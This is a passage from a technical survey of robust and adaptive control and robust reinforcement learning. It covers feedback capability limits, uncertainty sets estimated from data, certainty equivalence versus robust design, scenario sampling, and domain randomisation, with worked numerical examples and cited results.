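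Li and Shi extend the theorem to networks whose nodes all have the same unknown response f. Each node's next state combines its neighbours' responses with known weights. For a guarantee that covers networks of every shape, the limit on the slope is 2.914 divided by the largest total weight (in absolute value) entering any node. A particular network may have a higher limit. Even with two unconnected nodes, the limit could exceed 2.914, because each node's record gives information about the f they share, but Li and Shi leave this question open.

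### Many state variables

For two decades the exact limit was known only for a single state variable. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a sharp threshold exists in every dimension d. The model is the same, except that x, u and the noise are each lists of d numbers, and the slope is measured using Euclidean distance.

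Liu treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses the response at the current state. The opponent wins if the state escapes to infinity while all the responses fit a slope limit of L plus some fixed constant. Borel determinacy, a theorem from set theory, guarantees that one player has a winning strategy. The threshold Γ_d is the value of L at which the winner changes. A single controller stabilises every f with slope below Γ_d, without requiring the value of L. At Γ_d itself, every controller fails for some f, even without noise.

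The threshold never rises with d, and for large d it is approximately 1 + (log d)/(2d).

| State variables | Largest slope that feedback can handle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.914 |
| 100 | between 1 and 1.141 |
| 1,000 | between 1 and 1.01975 |

A slope below 1 needs no control, because with u = 0 the state shrinks whenever it is far from zero, apart from a bounded push. Feedback therefore nearly triples the tolerable slope when there is one state variable, but raises it by less than 2% when there are 1,000. With one variable, the state can leave the explored range only at its two ends. With many, it can leave in many directions, and a new state can be far from every earlier one without being much farther from zero.

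These figures apply only when nothing is known about f except its slope. According to Guo, adaptive control has a well-developed theory for linear systems with many unknown parameters, where observations in a few directions determine the response in all others.

Knowing that a winning strategy exists does not provide a practical controller, but Liu gives an explicit one, which cancels the nearest neighbour's response and aims for the starting state. His proof covers slopes up to 1.4 for two state variables, and his formula gives a limit of about 1.16 for three. The exact threshold is unknown for every fixed d above 1.

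Dependence on the past has a similar effect. Zhang and Guo, in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, study a single output whose next value depends on its last p values through an unknown function, with distances measured by adding up the differences. As Guo states it, stabilisation is impossible once L is large enough that

L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1)).

This gives 2.914 again for p = 1, about 1.80 for p = 2 and about 1.41 for p = 3. Guo's survey leaves open whether stabilisation is possible all the way up to these values.

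### Too long between measurements

Li and Xie note that strong enough nonlinear damping can stabilise the continuous-time version of their system for any b, because the controller can react before the state has moved far. But a digital controller measures the state only every h seconds and holds its action constant in between.

Guo considers the system dx/dt = f(x) + u, measured at intervals of h, where f is unknown except that |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c. He reports that a single controller can stabilize the system for every such f if Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, and that none can if Lh exceeds 7.53. Above 7.53, every controller has some f for which the size of the state at the k-th measurement is at least (Lh/2)^(k−1) · ch, even if the state starts at zero. At Lh = 8, this bound quadruples with every measurement.

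If L is 10 per second, measuring every 0.13 seconds is fast enough and measuring every 0.76 seconds is too slow. The range in between was still an open question in Guo's survey. So a designer who cannot narrow the set of possible responses may still be able to control the system with a faster sensor.

### Environments that change at every step

So far the environment has been unknown but fixed, which is why observations were useful. Now suppose that

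x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + b(t) u(t) + noise,

where a(t) and b(t) are drawn afresh at every step, independently of each other and of the past. The designer knows their means and variances. Past observations are then no help in predicting the next draw.

For a given state x and action u, the expected square of the next state is

[var(a) + mean(a)²] x² + 2 mean(a) mean(b) x u + [mean(b)² + var(b)] u²,

plus the variance of the noise. This is quadratic in u, and the best choice is

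u = − mean(a) mean(b) / [mean(b)² + var(b)] · x.

Substituting this back shows that the mean square of the state is multiplied at each step by

q = var(a) + mean(a)² var(b) / [mean(b)² + var(b)].

If q is below 1, the mean square settles at the noise variance divided by 1 − q. If q is 1 or more, it grows without limit under every policy, because no choice of u makes the factor smaller. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that the infinite-horizon optimal control problem has no solution beyond such a threshold.

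With mean(a) = 1.5, mean(b) = 1 and var(a) = 0.2, setting var(b) to 0.3 gives q = 0.72 and a long-run mean square 3.6 times the noise variance. Raising var(b) to 0.5 gives q = 0.95 and a long-run mean square 20 times the noise variance. Once var(b) reaches 0.8/1.45, or about 0.55, no controller can keep the mean square bounded.

Uncertainty about b matters because correcting the state also adds randomness. At var(b) = 0.5 the best gain is 1.0, compared with 1.5 if b were exactly 1. If mean(a)² + var(a) is below 1, no amount of variance in b causes a loss of control, since the designer can leave the state uncorrected. If b is known exactly and is not zero, the condition reduces to var(a) < 1, whatever the mean of a.

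These limits concern the mean square, which rare large excursions can dominate. Suppose b = 1 and a is Gaussian with variance 2. Under the policy that cancels the mean of a, the state typically shrinks when it is large, because the average logarithm of the random multiplier's absolute value is negative. The state then has a stable long-run distribution with infinite variance. Whether this counts as losing control depends on how much damage a rare excursion does.

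### Environments that switch occasionally

Between a constant environment and one redrawn at every step lies an environment that changes from time to time. Guo reports an exact condition for

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + u(t) + noise,

where a(t) switches between two values, A₁ and A₂, with probability p at each step, and the controller never observes a(t) directly. Some policy keeps the mean square bounded exactly when

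(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1.

The formula comes from the variance of the next value of a. When the state is large compared with the noise, the controller can tell from the last transition which value a had. The next value differs from it with probability p, so its variance given the last value is (A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p). The best action cancels the expected value of the next state, and the mean square of the state is then multiplied by this variance.

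| Probability of switching, p | Largest tolerable gap between A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32 |

At p = 0.5, past values give no information about the next one, and the condition becomes var(a) < 1, which agrees with the uncertainty threshold principle. The tolerable gap grows without bound as p approaches 0, as it does for an unknown constant, and also as p approaches 1, because an environment that switches at almost every step is easy to predict. The limit depends on the spread of the possible environments multiplied by a measure of how unpredictable the next one is.

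For larger systems with any finite number of hidden modes, Guo's corresponding condition is that a set of linked matrix equations has a positive definite solution. *A generalization of the uncertainty threshold principle* (Yaz, 1990) covers systems whose parameters both switch in this way and receive independent random disturbances at every step.

### Limited force and limited starting states

These theorems all assume unlimited force, which real motors don't have. If the pole's motor can push by at most 1, no controller can stabilize x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) once the tilt exceeds 5, even if the designer knows the model exactly. The adaptive controller above needed a push of 2,601 to recover from a starting state of 1. With limited force, a system can therefore be uncontrollable even well within the theorems' thresholds, especially if the controller has to let the state grow before it can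 estimate anything.

Two other assumptions in the models make the controller's task easier. The controller measures the state exactly, and in the problems with an unknown θ or f, the effect of its actions is known exactly.

In other respects, the theorems set a stricter standard than most designers need. They require stability from every starting state, but a machine usually has to work only within some range. For example, if b = 4, θ is known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the noise is at most 0.1, no policy stabilises the system from every starting state. But the fixed rule u(t) = −|x(t)|⁴ keeps the magnitude of the next state to at most 0.1|x(t)|⁴ + 0.1, so any state that starts within 2.1 of zero always stays within that range.

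The Xie–Guo limit does not rule out every useful policy for a steeper f either. The proof constructs a harmful f for one known deterministic rule, and there is no reason to expect the real f to match it. The theorem also leaves open how much a policy could gain by randomising its actions, which would prevent anyone from tailoring f to them in advance.

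## Sets estimated from data, and when to ignore them

A designer who can collect data can shrink the uncertainty set before choosing a policy. The set may be so wide that its guarantee is worthless when there are only a few observations, but with enough data the nominal model may be accurate enough to treat as exact.

### From counts to a radius

Suppose a designer observes n transitions from each state-action pair of an MDP with S states and A actions, and uses the observed frequencies as the nominal table. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual radius for a set around this table. With probability at least 1 − δ, every row of the true table lies within L1 distance

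r = √( (2/n) ln(S A 2^S / δ) )

of the matching nominal row.

The formula comes from bounding the probability of a large error in any row. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) limits the probability of overestimating a single group's probability by r/2 or more to at most exp(−n r²/2). There are 2^S groups and SA rows, so the probability of such an error anywhere is at most S A 2^S exp(−n r²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius.

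For 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 12.9. The radius is 0.51 with 100 samples per pair (2,000 in all) and 0.051 with 10,000 per pair. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so with six or fewer samples per pair the set contains every distribution. Similarly, when Schnitzer and colleagues build interval sets, they let each transition probability of a pair that never occurs in the data lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

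Raising the confidence level widens the radius only slightly, by 16% when δ is cut from 5% to 0.05%. Adding states has a much larger effect, because the logarithm contains 2^S. The samples needed per pair grow roughly in proportion to S, and the number of pairs grows too, so the total grows roughly with S². Keeping the radius at 0.051 takes 200,000 samples with 10 states and about 12 million with 100.

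Knowing how the states rank by value makes the set smaller, because only S groups of states then matter (the best state, the best two, and so on) instead of 2^S. Petrik and Russell's formula for this case has S²A/δ inside the logarithm. With 100 states and 100 samples per state-action pair, the radius falls from 1.25 to 0.51.

### From a radius to a change in return

How much can an error of r in every row change the return of a policy? Let the rewards depend only on the current state and action and lie between 0 and R. Let v and v̂ be the values of the same stationary policy under the true table P and the nominal table P̂. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

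v − v̂ = γ (P − P̂) v + γ P̂ (v − v̂).

The first term is the effect of one wrong step. Replacing a row of P̂ by the matching row of P moves at most r/2 of probability, and no two states differ in value by more than R/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γ r R/(2(1 − γ)). If D is the largest difference between v and v̂ in any state, the second term is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γ r R/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and so

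D ≤ γ r R / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, returns lie between 0 and 10 and the bound is 45r. The bound is about 2.3 for the set built from 10,000 samples per pair and 22.9 for the set built from 100. The second bound is useless because it exceeds the whole range of returns. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 52,000 samples per pair, or a million in all. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100 and the bound is 4,950r, so even 10,000 samples per pair give a bound of 252, which is also useless.

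The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the error in every row is in the most harmful direction and that values span their full range. Robust value iteration computes the actual worst case over the set, which may be much milder.

The same bound gives a guarantee for certainty equivalence. If no policy's return changes by more than D between the nominal and true tables, the best policy for the nominal table is within 2D of the best policy for the true one. The robust policy has the same guarantee, since any table in the set is within 2r of the truth. With 10,000 samples per pair, both policies are within 4.6 of the best. The robust policy has the higher worst-case value over the set, but this calculation gives no reason to expect it to do better in the true environment.

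### A valid floor from a set that omits the truth

So far the worst-case value has been a trustworthy floor because the set contains the true table. Petrik and Russell point out that this is more than the guarantee needs. Let v̂ now be the robust values of the chosen policy, and let p* be the true distribution over next states. The floor is valid if, in every state, for the action a that the policy takes there,

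min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) v̂(s′) ≤ Σ p*(s′) v̂(s′).

Under this condition, a robust Bellman update of v̂ is never higher than an update with the true table. The robust update leaves v̂ unchanged, so the true update cannot lower it. Repeated true updates never lower it either, and they converge to the policy's true values, which are therefore at least v̂.

An action that reaches states worth 10, 5 and 0 with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected value of 6.5. A set that contains only the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) omits the truth, yet its worst case is 5.5, which is a valid lower bound. If the states were worth 0, 5 and 10 instead, the same set would give a worst case of 4.5, which is above the true expected value of 3.5. Whether the set is safe therefore depends on the values of the states. A confidence region has to be safe for all possible values at once, which makes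 it larger than any single policy requires. The set in Lobo and colleagues' example, described earlier, guards against errors in every direction for the same reason.

The set should suit the robust values, but those values depend on the set. Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, handles this circularity by alternating between the two. It starts from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over tables given a prior and the data.

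1. Choose an initial list of values.
2. For each state-action pair, use posterior samples to find a number g that the true expected value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA). Any set containing a distribution with expected value at most g is safe for this list.
3. Find the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every list tried so far. The centre of the ball may move.
4. Solve the robust problem over these balls. If they are also safe for the resulting values, stop. Otherwise add those values to the collection and return to step 2.

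If the method stops, its floor is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. It may never stop, in which case the designer can use ordinary confidence regions for the pairs that still fail the test. The probability depends on the prior, so a badly chosen prior undermines the guarantee.

Petrik and Russell first tested the method on a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, aiming for 95% confidence. Over 200 simulated datasets, the floors from confidence regions were never too high, so they were lower than the 95% target required. RSVF's floors were too high about 5% of the time, as intended, and were closer to the true value. The nominal model's estimates were closer still, but they gave no meaningful protection against overestimating the true value. On two complete MDPs, a standard test problem called RiverSwim and a model of a growing animal population, RSVF again gave the tightest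 floors of the robust methods. None of these floors was too high, so even RSVF's smaller sets were more conservative than necessary.

### Robust design against certainty equivalence

Theorists have compared the two approaches in detail for linear systems with a quadratic cost. The designer wants to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic function of the state and action, such as x² + u², but has only estimates of A and B, each with error at most ε.

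*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposes a robust method with three steps. The designer runs experiments with random inputs to fit the system matrices A and B by least squares, bounds the errors in the fit, then solves a robust design problem over all systems within those bounds. Since the exact robust problem is intractable, the last step minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost. By the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable if every signal passed once through the model error and around the nominal loop returns at no more than a fraction h < 1 of its original size. The same argument shows that the square root of the average cost is then at most 1/(1 − h) times its value under the nominal model. The method minimises this bound by searching over h and solving a convex problem for each value tried.

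Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse certainty equivalence for the same problem. For small enough errors, the two excess costs over the optimum satisfy

robust method: excess ≤ C₁ ε

certainty equivalence: excess ≤ C₂ ε²,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the system. With N experiments, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the robust bound falls like 1/√N and the certainty-equivalence bound like 1/N. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as much data in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

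The excess cost grows with the square of the model error because the cost is flat at its minimum. A model error of ε shifts the controller's gain roughly in proportion to ε, and a small shift away from the best gain raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift. This reasoning fails once the shifted gain comes close to destabilising the true system, because the cost rises steeply there.

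The pole from earlier sections shows both effects. Suppose the designer has only an estimate of the growth factor, whose true value is 1.2, but knows everything else. The table gives the percentage by which the actual cost exceeds the optimal cost, which is still 1.95. The robust gain is the fixed gain with the lowest worst-case cost over all growth factors within the stated error of the estimate.

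| Error in the estimate | Certainty equivalence, estimate too low | Certainty equivalence, estimate too high | Robust gain, estimate too low | Robust gain, estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 38% | 1.8% | 166% |
| 0.8 | 3,260% | 125% | 65% | 611% |
| 0.9 | unstable | 182% | 194% | 1,358% |

At an error of 0.1, certainty equivalence has a maximum loss of 1.6%, while the loss from protecting against the worst case can reach 5.9%. At 0.5, certainty equivalence still has the smaller maximum loss. At 0.8, an estimate that is too low gives a gain that barely stabilises the pole, and at 0.9 the pole falls. The robust gain has a large loss at 0.8 and 0.9, but it keeps the pole stable.

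Dean and colleagues' linear bound applies to the excess of one tractable robust method, and the true excess may be smaller. The loss from robust design need not grow linearly with the error. In this example, the maximum loss from the robust gain also grows with the square of the error when errors are small, so doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the maximum loss from 5.9% to 24%.

The quadratic bound holds only for small model errors. Its constant includes the ninth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices. For the pole, Mania and colleagues' general theorem covers only errors below about 0.0005, although in the table certainty equivalence works well at errors hundreds of times larger. The linear bound covers errors up to about 0.07. Mania and colleagues conclude that certainty equivalence is better when the model error is small, and that robustness matters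 when the error is moderate.

Simulations by Dean and colleagues support this. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times on a slightly unstable system with three state variables. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But when it failed, nothing in the design calculation indicated a problem. With the robust method, the optimisation problem has no solution if the errors are too large, so the designer knows that more data are needed.

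Dean and colleagues compromised by minimising the nominal cost and using the uncertainty set only as a constraint, requiring the controller to stabilise every system in it. The excess cost was nearly ten times smaller than when minimising the worst-case bound. Mania and colleagues explain that this works because, with enough data, the constraint no longer excludes the nominally optimal controller and the method becomes certainty equivalence. The designer therefore doesn't need to decide in advance when the set is small enough to ignore.

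### How much data a chosen radius requires

In the problems above, the radius represents ignorance about one fixed environment, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A designer may also choose a fixed radius σ to cover differences between environments that more data cannot remove. For example, a robot trained in a simulator will work in a world that differs from the simulator, however long the training lasts. The designer samples from the nominal environment, here the simulator, and wants a policy that does well in every environment within σ of it.

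In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study how many samples this takes. They assume a simulator that can produce transitions from any state-action pair, rewards between 0 and 1, and an (s,a)-rectangular set. The algorithm estimates the nominal transition table from observed frequencies, then runs robust value iteration over the set centered on that estimate. The resulting policy must have a worst-case value within ε of the best achievable worst-case value.

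For an ordinary MDP, with σ = 0, the total number of samples required is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The value-change bound derived earlier would give S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is larger by a factor of S/(1 − γ), or 100 for ten states and γ = 0.9. Earlier published bounds for robust MDPs had the same inflated form.

Shi and colleagues study two ways of measuring the radius. The total variation distance is half the L1 distance. The chi-squared divergence of p from the nominal distribution p̂ is Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′), so a given change counts more if the nominal probability is small.

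| Set | Radius σ | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0 | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation | up to 1 − γ | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation | from 1 − γ to 1 | SA/((1 − γ)²σε²) |
| Chi-squared | about 1 | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Chi-squared | above 1/(1 − γ)³ | between SAσ/ε² and SAσ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

With γ = 0.99, the robust problem needs a tenth as many samples as the ordinary problem for a total variation radius of 0.1, but a hundred times as many for a chi-squared radius of 1. The upper and lower bounds match for almost all total variation radii σ, but for chi-squared sets they match only near σ = 1. At this γ, the chi-squared lower bound proves that the robust problem needs at least as many samples as the ordinary one for radii between about 0.01 and 5, and again above about a million. For radii between about 5 and a million, the gap between the bounds is too wide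 to show whether the robust problem needs more samples or fewer.

Total variation sets need fewer samples because Nature makes all states more alike. Whatever the current state, Nature can move up to σ of the probability to the worst state. If M and m are the highest and lowest robust values, then

M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm], and so M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γσ).

At γ = 0.99, the best and worst states can differ in value by 100 when σ = 0, but by at most 9.2 when σ = 0.1. A mistake about which state comes next therefore matters much less when σ = 0.1, so the designer can tolerate a rougher estimate of the transition probabilities.

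Part of this reduction in samples comes from holding ε fixed while the range of possible values shrinks. An error of 1 is small when values can differ by 100, but not when they can differ by only 9. If the designer instead requires an error of at most 5% of the largest possible difference, the rates imply that the robust problem at σ = 0.1 needs roughly ten times as many samples as the ordinary one. The result therefore does not show that a large radius makes good robust policies easier to recognise.

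Chi-squared sets are demanding because the worst case depends on the variance of the values as well as on their mean. Suppose that an action fails with nominal probability q. The largest failure probability in the set is

q + √(σ q(1 − q)).

With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is about 11%. A total variation set of radius 0.1 also gives 11%, since its worst case is q + 0.1. An error in q changes the total variation worst case by the same amount, but it changes the chi-squared worst case by about six times as much, because the square root is steep near zero. Estimating the chi-squared worst case to the same accuracy therefore takes about 35 times as many samples.

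The problem gets worse for rarer failures. With q = 0.001 and σ = 10, the worst-case failure probability is 10%. A designer who takes 100 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the estimated q and the estimated worst case are both 0.

### Learning by interaction

Many learners have no simulator that can start from any state. They have to reach a state before they can learn about it, and their mistakes along the way reduce the reward they collect.

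In linear systems, this is a mild handicap, since every transition gives information about the same A and B. A learner can add random noise of variance s² to its actions and keep updating its model. Over T steps, the noise adds about T s² to the total cost, and the model error falls to about 1/(s√T). If the excess cost per step from model error is proportional to the error, the total excess is about √T/s + T s². With the best s, this grows like T^(2/3), the rate Mania and colleagues report for an earlier method based on the robust controller. If the excess cost per step is instead proportional to the square of the error, the total is about 1/s² + T s², which grows like √T with the best s. Certainty equivalence achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the total is 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate and 1,000 at the √T rate.

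In an MDP, data about one state may provide no information about another, and robustness can then make learning impossible. Suppose a vehicle earns 1 for every step on a road and never leaves the road in training. After deployment, every row of its transition table may shift by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so at each step it may slide into a ditch with probability 0.1. It earns nothing in the ditch, where one of two actions would normally return it to the road and the other leaves it there.

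With γ = 0.9, a policy that uses the right action in the ditch has a worst-case value of 9.1, and one that uses the wrong action has 5.3. Training cannot reveal which action is right, because the vehicle never enters the ditch during training. Without knowing the right action, the best stationary policy chooses at random in the ditch, which gives a worst-case value of 8.5. If there were a hundred actions and only one worked, this would fall to 5.5. An ordinary learner doesn't have this problem, because it needs to do well only in the training environment, where the ditch never occurs.

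Data from a fixed log have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues extend their results to logs in which every state-action pair makes up at least a share μ of the data, and 1/μ then replaces SA in the rates. If the rarest pair makes up one ten-thousandth of the log, this factor is 10,000. If some pair never appears, μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

Robust learning can become possible again if the learner has a simulator that can place the vehicle in the ditch, or if there is a known worst outcome, such as a crash after which the vehicle earns nothing. For total variation sets, the worst-case expected value depends only on the nominal distribution, the values of the states reachable under it, and the lowest value of any state. If Nature can cause a crash directly, it uses its whole 0.1 for that, and the worst-case value is 5.3 whatever the vehicle would do in the ditch. The learner can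 then find the best robust policy from data on the road alone, but only because the guarantee is now so low that knowing how to leave the ditch could not improve it.

A chi-squared set also removes the obstacle, because it excludes every transition that has nominal probability zero. The ditch then doesn't affect the calculation, but the guarantee no longer covers environments where the vehicle can slide into it. If the vehicle slides into the ditch with probability 0.001 in training, a set with σ = 10 allows this probability to be as high as 0.1. The learner can then discover the right action, but it reaches the ditch only about once every thousand steps on the road.

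## Guaranteeing most of a large set by sampling

More data can shrink an uncertainty set, but some sets stay large because the designer wants one policy for environments that actually differ. Such a set can have too many corners to check. If the designer can accept a policy that fails on a small fraction of the models, the designer can check a random sample of them instead, and the sample size need not depend on the number of parameters.

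### Testing a finished policy

A designer can test a policy on models drawn independently from a probability distribution over the set. If the policy fails on more than a fraction ε of the models, weighted by that distribution, each test exposes the failure with probability greater than ε, so the policy passes all N tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, this falls below one in a million at N = 1,375. If the policy passes 1,375 tests, the designer can therefore claim with 99.9999% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of models.

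The argument holds for any policy, including a neural network, but the designer must draw the test models after fixing the policy. If the designer tunes the policy on the same 1,375 models, success on them proves much less.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach makes one sample serve for the design as well. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi set it out in *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006). The designer draws N models, finds the best design that works for all N, and ignores the rest of the set. If the design problem is convex with d unknowns, and

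N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with confidence 1 − β the design fails on at most a fraction ε of all models. Here β is the chance of drawing a misleading sample.

Suppose a designer wants a common Lyapunov function xᵀPx, which must shrink at every step under each model, for a system with four state variables. The symmetric matrix P has ten distinct entries, so d = 10. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 200 × (13.816 + 10), which rounds up to 4,764 models. The number is the same whether the models have 3 unknown parameters or 3,000. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) uses this property to design controllers that re-plan at every step. For a given probability of success, the computing effort does not depend on how complex the model set is.

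Halving ε doubles the sample size, but greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Cutting β to one in a trillion raises the number only to 7,527. If no P works for the sampled models, then certainly none works for the whole set.

The formula contains d because at most d of the sampled models determine the solution of a convex problem with d unknowns. For example, if the one unknown is the strength a motor needs to handle every load in a sample, it depends only on the heaviest load. In general, the designer could delete all but d of the models and get the same design, so the other N − d serve as tests. For any particular choice of d models, a design that fails on more than a fraction ε of the full set passes those tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). Since the designer doesn't know in advance which d models will matter, this bound must be multiplied by the number of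 ways to choose d models from N.

In the example, this simple argument requires about 8,900 models. Campi and Simone Garatti later proved a sharper result in *The exact feasibility of randomized solutions of uncertain convex programs* (2008) that requires only about 3,260. The formula above is a looser but easier-to-use version of their result.

### What the sampled guarantee needs

Many design problems are not convex. For the four-variable system with one motor, a change of variables makes the joint search for P and a linear controller convex. The search then has 14 unknowns, and the formula requires 5,564 models. But no such change is known for most policies, and finding a good stationary policy for a list of transition tables is NP-hard. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) extends the method to one class of non-convex problems.

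A designer can also avoid the need for convexity by fixing a list of K candidate policies before sampling and choosing one that succeeds on every sampled model. Then (ln K + ln(1/β))/ε models are enough, which is 2,764 for a million candidates. A small neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives about 22 million models, and the chosen network would have to succeed on all of them.

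The need for a probability distribution is harder to avoid. A guarantee that a policy fails on at most 1% of models is about a share of the set, measured by the designer's distribution. The true environment is one particular aircraft or patient, which nobody drew from that distribution. The guarantee means at most a 1% chance of failure only if the distribution matches how environments arise, or at least what the designer believes about them.

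Suppose a machine has 30 components, and the designer draws the wear of each one independently and uniformly between new and worn out. If the controller fails only when all 30 are more than half worn, the failures make up about a billionth of the set, and 4,764 samples will almost certainly miss them. The guarantee is correct, but drawing the wear independently assumes that components do not age together, and in an old machine all 30 may well be more than half worn.

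A bound on the error in the sampling distribution would help limit the real failure probability. If no group of models arises more than ten times as often in reality as in the sampling distribution, a failure share of 1% means a failure probability of at most 10%. But for a fleet made up mostly of old machines, the factor would be close to a billion. A worst-case guarantee covers the old machine no matter how rarely the sampling distribution would produce it.

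### Training on the average or on the worst case

Engineers who train neural-network policies in simulation also sample models, usually without any guarantee. In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as mass, friction or sensor delay. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Draw a value for each parameter from its range.
2. Run the policy in the resulting simulator for one episode.
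3. Adjust the network's weights to raise the return.

*RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust learning, points out that this approximately maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents that use software tools, introducing noisy text, failing interfaces and irrelevant tools instead of changing mass and friction.

Pinto and colleagues developed adversarial training for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A second learner, the adversary, pushes on the robot's body to mimic the effects of modelling errors, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy, starting with the policy. The adversary thus approximates the minimisation over models in the max-min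 problem.

Both problems have exact solutions for the pole with the same cost as before. Let the growth factor a lie between 0.7 and 1.7, with a nominal value of 1.2.

| What the gain minimises | Gain | Cost at a = 1.2 | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 9.1 |
| Average cost (domain randomisation) | 0.95 | 2.03 | 2.34 | 4.4 |
| Highest cost (adversarial training) | 1.20 | 2.44 | 2.68 | 3.3 |

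Averaging halves the highest cost and raises the nominal cost by only 4%, compared with 25% for the worst-case design.

Alternating training can fail even on this problem. The best gain for a = 1.7 is 1.30. The adversary does most damage to that gain by choosing a = 0.7, for which the best gain is 0.39. Against 0.39, the adversary returns to a = 1.7, and the pole falls. Retraining fully at every turn would cycle between these two gains and never find 1.20, although small steps would settle near it. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) describes Pinto and colleagues' method as likely to be unstable because its policy learns in an environment that keeps changing. The paper's own method, M2TD3, has the same worst-case objective but uses a different optimisation strategy.

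### The Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known early success of domain randomisation. OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Standard software worked out the moves, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

In earlier work, the group had spent months choosing the ranges by hand through trial and error, so this time it used an algorithm to widen them during training.

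1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter, set it to the upper or lower end of its current range, and draw the others at random.
3. Measure the policy's performance there, and average the results once there are enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

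The policy trains on draws from the current ranges. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². Training therefore determines the uncertainty set, which keeps growing as long as the policy performs well enough at its edges. The algorithm sets only one parameter at a time to its limit, so it does not specifically test the corners, where many parameters are extreme at once.

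Akkaya and colleagues compared widths on a simpler task, turning a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. Width is the geometric mean of the parameter ranges, relative to ranges that people had chosen. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Ranges | Relative width | Training time | Mean targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 1 | 13.8 days | 2.7 |
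| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 0.6 days | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 4.4 days | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 13.8 days | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 2.1 | much longer | 32.0 |

The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run, so the policies with wider ranges also had more training. The fairest comparison is between the policies trained on the hand-chosen and large automatic ranges, which had the same training time and settings. The policy trained on the wider set still did better, by 13.3 to 2.7.

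Fully scrambling the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it, took 43 operations. In ten trials using a cube with sensors that measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed all 43 operations 20% of the time and at least half of them 60% of the time. With cameras alone, the rates were 0% and 20%. Training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

The network used its memory to adapt to the simulator it was in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flips slowed down again. A small classifier could predict from the memory's contents, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger than average.

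### How the gap grows with the number of simulators

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study how well a policy trained on an average over M simulators does in the real environment, which one of the simulators matches. They assume that training finds whichever policy with memory has the highest average return when all M simulators are equally likely. The gap is the best possible return in the real environment over H steps minus the trained policy's return there.

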